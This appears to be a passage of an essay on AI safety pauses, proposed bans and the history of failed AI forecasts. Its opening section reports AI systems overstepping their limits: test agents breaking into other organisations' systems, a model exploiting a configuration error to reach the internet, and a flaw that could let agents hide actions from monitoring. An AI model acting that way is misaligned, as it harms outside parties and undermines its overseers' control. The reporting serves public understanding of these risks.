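In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepared the latest models for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

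In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped nearly all work with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

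Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
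| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Nearly all work with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. AI has recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about one point every 25 days, so the pauses would have set OpenAI back about one point if they had stopped all its progress. They did not stop all of it, because other training continued during the August pause. Shelving a release may slow a company even less, since it can still use the unreleased model in its own research. Anthropic's pause was also partial, and the company had released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, by late November.

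To make it safe to continue, OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. More incidents therefore seem likely, but so far each one has shown OpenAI what to fix as well as giving it a reason to stop.

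### Whether people would stop for good

Some people want much more than a pause. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has signed a petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to halt the development of superintelligence, according to CBS News. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

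Even some heads of AI companies have called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Amodei's proposals would delay AI and perhaps make it safer, but they are meant to slow its development rather than end it.

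Competition makes it hard to go further. A company that stops alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and a country that stops alone may fear losing a military advantage, as the cadets and staff at West Point told Chalmers. The US government has also shown little interest in a halt (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). A ban in one country would leave the others free to continue, as happened with nuclear power. Germany decided to give it up after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but by the time it closed its last reactors in 2023, China had about four times as many reactors as in 2011.

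A much worse accident could change these incentives. If an AI killed a million people, governments that now compete might agree to a ban within weeks. But the accident would have to be terrible enough to persuade every major government, and still leave those governments strong enough to enforce the ban. People would also have to conclude that better safeguards could not solve the problem, or they would probably treat the ban as a long pause.

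The ban would become harder to enforce if chips and algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even without growth in investment. At a fourfold annual fall, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Inspectors could start by watching a few dozen huge data centres, but within a decade they might have to watch small businesses and private homes. Training a new model costs more than running an old one, but it is also getting cheaper. To stop these costs from falling, the ban would have to cover research on chips and algorithms too, including much that has other uses.

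Awret describes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a different solution to the enforcement problem. People would build an "AI Nanny", a machine with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, to delay the singularity until they understood it better, or to prevent it forever. If the Nanny were better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, building it would mean AI had already surpassed human intelligence, and the ban would only stop AI from advancing further. A Nanny that was superhuman only at surveillance would avoid this problem, but people might find ways to outwit it.

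How long a ban has to last also depends on how far away the technology is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that current systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. If she is right, a ban would have more time to take hold, but it would also have to survive more elections, wars and changes of government before anyone could tell whether it had prevented anything. If a ban has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting 35 years is about even, and its chance of lasting 200 is less than 2 percent. For a ban to have a good chance of lasting forever, the yearly risk would have to keep falling fast enough, as with fatal errors in self-modification. That might happen if people stopped wanting more capable machines, or if the knowledge of how to build them disappeared. Otherwise, each generation would have to decide again not to build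 them.

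## The record of failed forecasts about AI and other technologies

A forecaster can allow for ceilings, self-destruction and bans and still be wrong because of something nobody considered. No one can examine an unforeseen factor in advance, so the evidence that such factors matter has to come from earlier forecasts that failed. The best known are predictions that AI would arrive decades ago, but experts have also dismissed technologies that were built a few years later. Getting a date wrong is a different mistake from being wrong about what is possible.

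### What the first AI researchers overlooked

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four researchers expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer, which was too hopeful. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reports that McCarthy explained fifty years later that AI was harder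 than they had thought.

The four had good reason to be confident at the time, according to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a study of five well-known forecasts. They had often made progress on complicated problems by starting with simple models. Computers could already do calculations that otherwise required highly trained people, so understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, didn't seem likely to be much harder. In fact, the tasks people find easiest are often the hardest for computers, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. People don't notice how much work their brains do to recognise a face or follow a conversation, so they underestimate how much a machine would have to do.

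McCarthy and colleagues also thought the main obstacle was their inability to write good enough programs, and that the size of the machines mattered less. The IBM 701, which one of them had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about three pages of plain text. The methods that eventually worked need enormously more memory and speed, as well as ideas that nobody had in 1955.

Two years later Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech's four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable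 aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

None of these predictions had come true by 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though people had supplied the conjecture. In the same decade a program by the composer David Cope wrote pieces that some listeners mistook for Bach's. The prediction about psychology still hasn't come true.

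Chess illustrates what went wrong with AI forecasts. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead two moves by each side means considering about 1.5 million lines of play. Looking ahead four moves by each side means considering more than two trillion, and each further move by each side multiplies the number by 1,225. This is called a combinatorial explosion. A program can skip many lines that good players would avoid, but the number it has to examine still grows exponentially.

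In 1957 a chess program by Alex Bernstein, running on an IBM 704, considered only seven moves in each position and looked two moves ahead for each side. It took about eight minutes to examine the resulting 2,401 lines, or about five a second. Forty years later, Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. That is about 25 doublings in speed, or one every 19 months.

Simon knew about the explosion in possible moves, but he expected heuristics, or rules of thumb, to let a computer ignore nearly all of them, as a human player does. McCarthy and colleagues had also noted in their proposal that trying every possible answer is inefficient. These researchers identified the right factor but badly underestimated it, so their failed forecasts are weaker evidence for unforeseen factors than they first appear.

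Simon never accepted that his predictions had been wrong. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again in the same position. Computers did eventually do what he predicted in chess, but thirty years later than he said they would.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, made the broader claim in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People more often quote a prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust that quotation. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as almost ready to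 explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But the 1967 prediction, which was also wrong, is in Minsky's own book.

Minsky's generation of researchers underestimated how much common-sense knowledge machines would need. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen." To translate this, a machine has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so "pen" here means a child's playpen. That fact isn't in any dictionary, and people know a vast number of such facts without having explicitly learned them. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

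Bar-Hillel concluded that giving a machine all this knowledge was a fantasy. He was right that nobody could type it in, but language models later picked up much of it by learning to predict text, a method that neither he nor the optimists had considered.

### How common the over-optimism was

Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI was highest from 1956 to 1973. I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, also gave dates for it. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that making it as intelligent as a human baby, and then as Newton, would be mostly a matter of cost. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent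 machine in about 1994, 16 years later than his 1962 date for the explosion.

But most researchers published no dates, and the cautious ones may have had less reason to write about the subject. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. So about three in five expected it by 2022, which was too early, but only about a quarter were as optimistic as Good.

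By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was. Another wave of excitement followed in the early 1980s. Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, although people often cite it as a second failed prediction of human-level AI. Some of these systems were useful, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The common story that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed therefore relies heavily on the years before the mid-1970s.

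Some people at the time saw what the optimists missed. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth four, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single part had an easily described job. Neural networks are much like this, though they run on ordinary chips. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have agreed with Shannon after more than 40 hours of studying the field at the time, but might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15. He admits it is hard to be sure in hindsight.

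### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most thorough early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he described a cycle in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of the 1960s to end the same way, and it did. Armstrong and colleagues find that he was also right about the reasons. He saw that human language is full of ambiguity, that people resolve it from context, and that they recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of. The programs of the time handled symbols according to explicit rules and had no good way to do any of this.

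Dreyfus went wrong when he treated the failings of existing programs as limits on computers in general. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, that nobody could then do anything directly towards building an intelligent machine, and that people would have to consider non-digital machines in the long run. Digital computers have since beaten the best players at chess and learned to translate most texts well. Armstrong and colleagues say he didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods to overcome the problems he had identified.

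Muehlhauser argues in Dreyfus's defense that he often wrote "digital computer" when the context shows he meant one programmed with the symbolic rules of the time. Read that way, many of his claims hold up well. But the claim that nobody could do anything directly was too strong even then, because Frank Rosenblatt had already built a simple neural network that learned from examples.

AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misrepresented him, partly because he was rude about them. Armstrong and colleagues concede that people in 1965 had sensible reasons to trust the experts over Dreyfus, an outsider with no training in computing. They add that most predictions by outsiders are wrong, so his success doesn't justify believing the next outsider.

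### The study of ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to find out how forecasters usually do, which single examples can't show. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

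Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 forecasts into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster put the chance at 50 percent, or the median answer to a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for something less or more capable than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala call weak evidence for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Such a forecast makes the forecaster's work seem important, and the forecaster may well have retired before anyone can show that it was wrong. The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. If that were true, the predicted dates should cluster around the end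 of the forecasters' own expected lives, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked this way came within five years of it.

Their most striking result was that experts did no better than anyone else. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and so did a graph of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

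This result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how each person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, so Armstrong and Sotala had evidently taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. The 2014 study had repeated the original claim.

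Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts now look quite different, though some groups are very small. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median forecast since 2000 from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. People may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close, or they may know more about it than others. AI Impacts thinks this selection effect explains part of the gap but can't rule out that expertise also contributes.

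AI Impacts found other problems in the data. Some predictions appeared twice, and some surveys of many people counted as one prediction. After these and other corrections, 65 predictions were left. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 percent of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who make public predictions tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

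After the corrections, the best evidence of unusual optimism comes from before 1980. The dataset has six predictions from that time, and all six gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it about once in 64 times. Most of the other predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about whether the expected date keeps receding. Since human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, every prediction whose date had passed had necessarily failed, so the dataset can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

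### Why experts forecast AI badly

Armstrong and colleagues offer a better reason than the faulty comparison to distrust the predicted dates. Studies across many fields show that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years waits most of a career for a single result.

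Some kinds of progress are easier to predict than others. People can estimate fairly well how long a project will take if it needs only money and hard work. Moore's law held for decades because the efforts of many engineers averaged out. But mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because nobody knows what idea the proof will need. People who forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assume that only hard work remains. If AI also needs a new idea, their date could be wrong by decades in either direction.

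The futurist Ray Kurzweil relied mostly on trends in computing power, and his predictions partly test that method. In 1999 he described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided his description into 172 statements and collected 531 judgements of them from nine volunteers, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers judged 42 percent true or weakly true, 46 percent false or weakly false, and the rest impossible to classify. This was a respectable result, because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil himself judged 102 out of 108 correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his trends deserve more trust than his judgement.

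The other two cases in their study are arguments that imply predictions without giving dates. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program that only manipulates symbols understands nothing, however well it performs. His argument set no limit on performance, but it implied that researchers were wrong to think their symbolic programs understood words like "red" or "block". The field later moved away from such programs. The second case is Omohundro's argument that capable agents will protect themselves, which they consider a good warning about what AI might do but a poor guide to what it certainly will do.

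### Experts who were too pessimistic

Shannon thought forecasters were more often too cautious than too bold. In 1963 he wrote that they extend current trends in a straight line and can't foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as fanciful.

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. The exact number is doubtful, because it comes from Wilbur's own memory and a later biography of the brothers has him say a thousand years. He was discouraged because their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 small model wings, and found that a number engineers had used for over a century was about 50 percent too high. Much of the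 difficulty that Wilbur had attributed to flight itself came from errors in the published data.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a similar misjudgement about nuclear energy. According to *The Times*, he said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was describing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that they used more energy than they released. Each hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. But the physicist Leo Szilard read the report and realised that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, might work better. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction could spread by itself.

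In a short book of 1937, Rutherford left open the possibility of nuclear power if someone could find a way to produce large numbers of slow neutrons using little energy. He died that year, and in December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the missing process, fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus.

In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi, one of the leading experts on neutrons, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant about 10 percent. The answer depended on how many further fissions each fission causes on average, which nobody had measured. At 0.9, a reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions falls to about 5 after fifty generations, while at 1.1 it grows to over 100,000. Experiments soon showed that each fission releases more than two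 neutrons, enough to sustain a reaction even though some escape or are absorbed without causing fission. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942. He had good reason to expect failure and was wrong, though this doesn't prove he judged badly, since events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen.

Much more recently, experts on Go were too pessimistic about computers. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from, so looking ahead two moves by each side means considering nearly four billion sequences, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had invented the search method that the best Go programs used, told *Wired* that it might take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the next year and Lee Sedol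 in 2016.

Unlike Simon, who had underestimated the combinatorial explosion, the Go experts overestimated it. The size of the search mattered less once a neural network could learn which moves were worth considering and which positions were good. Coulom's estimate shows that knowing the field well did little to help forecasters anticipate the effect of a new method. He knew as much as anyone about computer Go, yet the result he was forecasting came in less than two years, about a fifth of the time he had estimated.

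### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because they name particular tests and dates. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Most of the predictions about events were on schedule, but progress on the quantities the group could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year's predicted progress would take about 18 months. In July 2026 the group revised its estimate of the pace to nearer 75 percent. Like Kurzweil, the group graded its own forecasts, but it gave itself a much less favorable grade.

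According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters as a whole also overestimated that year's progress, but they shouldn't change their views much because of it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved later during 2025.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. A panel of experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on a hard coding test to be about 14 percent in 2026, and a model reached 33 percent. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, so the true size of the error is uncertain. Predicted arrival dates for AI have also moved much closer over a longer period. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports a Metaculus median of 2033 in February 2026, compared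 with typical expert estimates of around 2060 six years earlier. If AI were always twenty years away, the expected date would have moved from about 2040 to 2046 over those six years.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that reviewed the *AI 2027* models before publication, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. During 2025 the scenario's authors moved towards that view, but in early 2026 two of them moved back. A year after the review, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's details, which had seemed far-fetched, were now "scarily close" to reality.

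The most recent change was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario if METR is right about how much of it is due to AI. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August the most optimistic of them had thought there was only an even chance of one arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

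One confidential investigation moved their forecast by more than a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that other researchers have become similarly alarmed and some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the public evidence. He had already argued that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real research, and he thinks newer data from OpenAI and Google confirm this. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks the forecasters overlooked how messy real work is, because a test that a computer can mark has to leave out most of the mess. He doesn't blame them, since they had no such data when they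 made their forecasts. The two sides' predictions for the next year or two differ sharply, so at least one side will soon find out that it was wrong, which took decades for Simon and Minsky.

### Errors of date and errors of possibility

The optimists in these examples were wrong about dates, while several of the pessimists were wrong about what was possible. This is partly because building a machine refutes the claim that nobody can build it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that later ones will fail too. Showing that a machine is impossible usually requires a proof or a law of nature.

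In the 1920s David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his time, hoped for a general method for deciding whether any given conclusion follows from a set of axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists, so further work could not rescue his plan. Hilbert had not considered that a precise mathematical question might have no general method of solution.

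| Forecast | Direction | Wrong about | Factor missed or misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, a method to settle what follows from any axioms (1920s) | Too optimistic | Possibility | Undecidability |
| McCarthy and colleagues, a significant advance in one summer (1955) | Too optimistic | Date | Difficulty of tasks that people find easy |
| Simon, a computer chess champion within ten years (1957) | Too optimistic | Date | Combinatorial explosion |
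| Good, an intelligence explosion in 1978 (1962) | Too optimistic | Date | Difficulty of matching even a simple animal |
| Minsky, AI substantially solved within a generation (1967) | Too optimistic | Date | Common-sense knowledge |
| *AI 2027*, the pace of progress in 2025 (2025) | Too optimistic | Date | Disputed; perhaps the messiness of real work |
| Wright, no flight for fifty years (1901) | Too pessimistic | Date | Errors in published data on lift |
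| Rutherford, no useful power from atoms (1933) | Too pessimistic | Possibility, with the methods he knew | Fission and the chain reaction |
| Fermi, a chain reaction only 10 percent likely (1939) | Too pessimistic | Possibility | Number of neutrons that fission releases |
| Bar-Hillel, no machine with common-sense knowledge (1960) | Too pessimistic | Possibility | Learning from text |
| Dreyfus, digital computers near their limit (1965) | Too pessimistic | Possibility | Learning from examples |
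| Hut, a hundred years to win at Go (1997) | Too pessimistic | Date | Neural networks that judge moves and positions |
| Coulom, ten more years to win at Go (2014) | Too pessimistic | Date | The same |
| Expert panel, 14 percent on a coding test in 2026 | Too pessimistic | Date | Not yet clear |

Some of the obstacles that delayed AI remain. No computer can search every possible chess game to the end, and nobody has written down everything a person knows about everyday objects such as boxes and pens. Machines surpassed the best chess players and learned to translate by methods that required neither. Undecidability also remains, but it applies to human mathematicians too.

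## How much weight unforeseen factors deserve

The record of failed forecasts suggests an argument against AI surpassing people that doesn't depend on any particular obstacle:

1. Confident forecasts about AI have failed because of factors that the forecasters had not listed.
2. Today's forecasts resemble those earlier ones in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore there are probably factors today that nobody has listed.
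4. Therefore AI may never surpass human intelligence.

The conclusion is almost impossible to deny, because "may" covers any chance above zero. The argument matters only if it gives people a reason to change their estimate of that chance.

### From failed forecasts to unknown obstacles

The first premise is true of some forecasts but not all. Simon knew about the combinatorial explosion in chess but misjudged its size. Other forecasts were less bold than their reputation suggests. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and people often quote this as a failed prediction of human-level AI. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of problem solving and in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. A 1977 article quotes John McCarthy as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins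 and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years, a range wide enough to leave room for factors nobody has listed.

The second premise relies on what Armstrong and colleagues call the outside view, which means grouping past cases and expecting a new case to turn out like them. They cite evidence that this improves forecasts in some fields but complain that people rarely justify the grouping. As a test, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on simple neural networks, and funding for such networks soon almost disappeared. If funders had reacted differently, neural networks might have matured earlier, and some of the old predicted dates would have been closer to correct. The size of the early errors therefore depended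 partly on accidents that need not recur.

Today's forecasters also have better evidence than Simon's generation, which had no general measure of progress and no machine that could do most of the tasks in question. But they still have to judge how far success on tidy problems will carry over to untidy ones, which the first AI researchers misjudged.

Even so, probably no one has yet listed every factor that matters. The third step is therefore reasonable, but it leaves open whether the missing factors will help or hinder. In 2017 eight Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes it as a jolt to a field that had lagged for decades behind some futurists' predictions. A careful forecaster in 2015 could have listed many obstacles to machines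 that write fluent prose, but not the invention that would overcome several of them.

There have been more such surprises since. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, and Williams reports that others have independently verified it. According to thezvi, even METR's team had not expected to find that AI was substantially accelerating Anthropic's progress.

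Unforeseen factors have thus moved dates in both directions, which is a reason to widen a forecast's range at both ends. Bostrom gave this advice in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He cited a survey of AI researchers who put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 50 percent, and warned that it could come much sooner or very much later.

The fourth step requires an unlisted factor that is permanent and blocks every way of building such an AI. Of the well-known failed forecasts, only Hilbert's ran into an obstacle of that kind, undecidability. The record is therefore a good reason to be less confident about AI, but it provides little support for the prediction that AI will never surpass people.

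### Whether there are more ways to fail

A defender of the argument can reply that helpful and harmful surprises don't balance. A railway can't open until its track, signals, trains and drivers are all ready. If the signals are a year late, the line opens a year late, but if they are a year early, it opens no sooner. Similarly, when a predicted event depends on many things going right, an unknown factor is more likely to delay it than to bring it forward.

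*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes a forecast of this form. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043, and break the question into ten steps. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Their question was not whether AI would surpass human intelligence, so the last column adds how each step bears on that.

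| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Bearing on surpassing people |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | Necessary |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Probably necessary by that date |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Not necessary |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not necessary |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | Not necessary |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Mostly a delay |
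| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Mostly a delay |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Mostly a delay |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Mostly a delay |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | Mostly a delay |

The product of the ten estimates is 0.4 percent. Removing the three steps that surpassing people doesn't require raises it to about 9 percent, and removing the five derailments as well raises it to 24 percent. These figures are rough because the later estimates assume the earlier steps, but they show that most of the pessimism concerns cheap, widespread AI by a certain date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely eventually.

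They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They warn against overlooking parallel routes to the same goal and forgetting that success at one step makes the next more likely, and they believe they avoided both errors. Small errors in this method compound quickly. If each of ten steps really has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all succeed is about 60 percent. Someone who puts each step at 85 percent, which seems fair, gets about 20 percent.

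The opposite error is also possible. The short post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimating the chance of each, makes the outcome look too likely. If four independent routes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 percent. Guessing 25 percent for each raises the estimate to 68 percent.

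For AI to surpass people, someone must be able to build such an AI, want to, and remain able to until it is finished. The forecast fails if any of these conditions does, but there are several ways to meet the first. Bostrom thought in 2014 that several lines of research should eventually produce such an AI, though nobody knew which would be first. Many companies are also trying at once, and those that fail can try again.

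A deadline makes the forecast more like the railway, because there may be no time for a second attempt. Without a deadline, the defender's principle counts against the forecast that AI will never surpass people, because that requires every route to fail, in every country, for good.

The defender can still appeal to a factor that blocks all the routes at once, such as a low ceiling on every kind of machine. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success if no such factor exists. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 76 percent. A 20 percent chance that such a factor does exist lowers this to 61 percent. Adding more routes raises the figure, but never above 80 percent. An appeal to unforeseen factors is therefore strongest when it concerns something that all the routes share.

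### When the argument itself may be wrong

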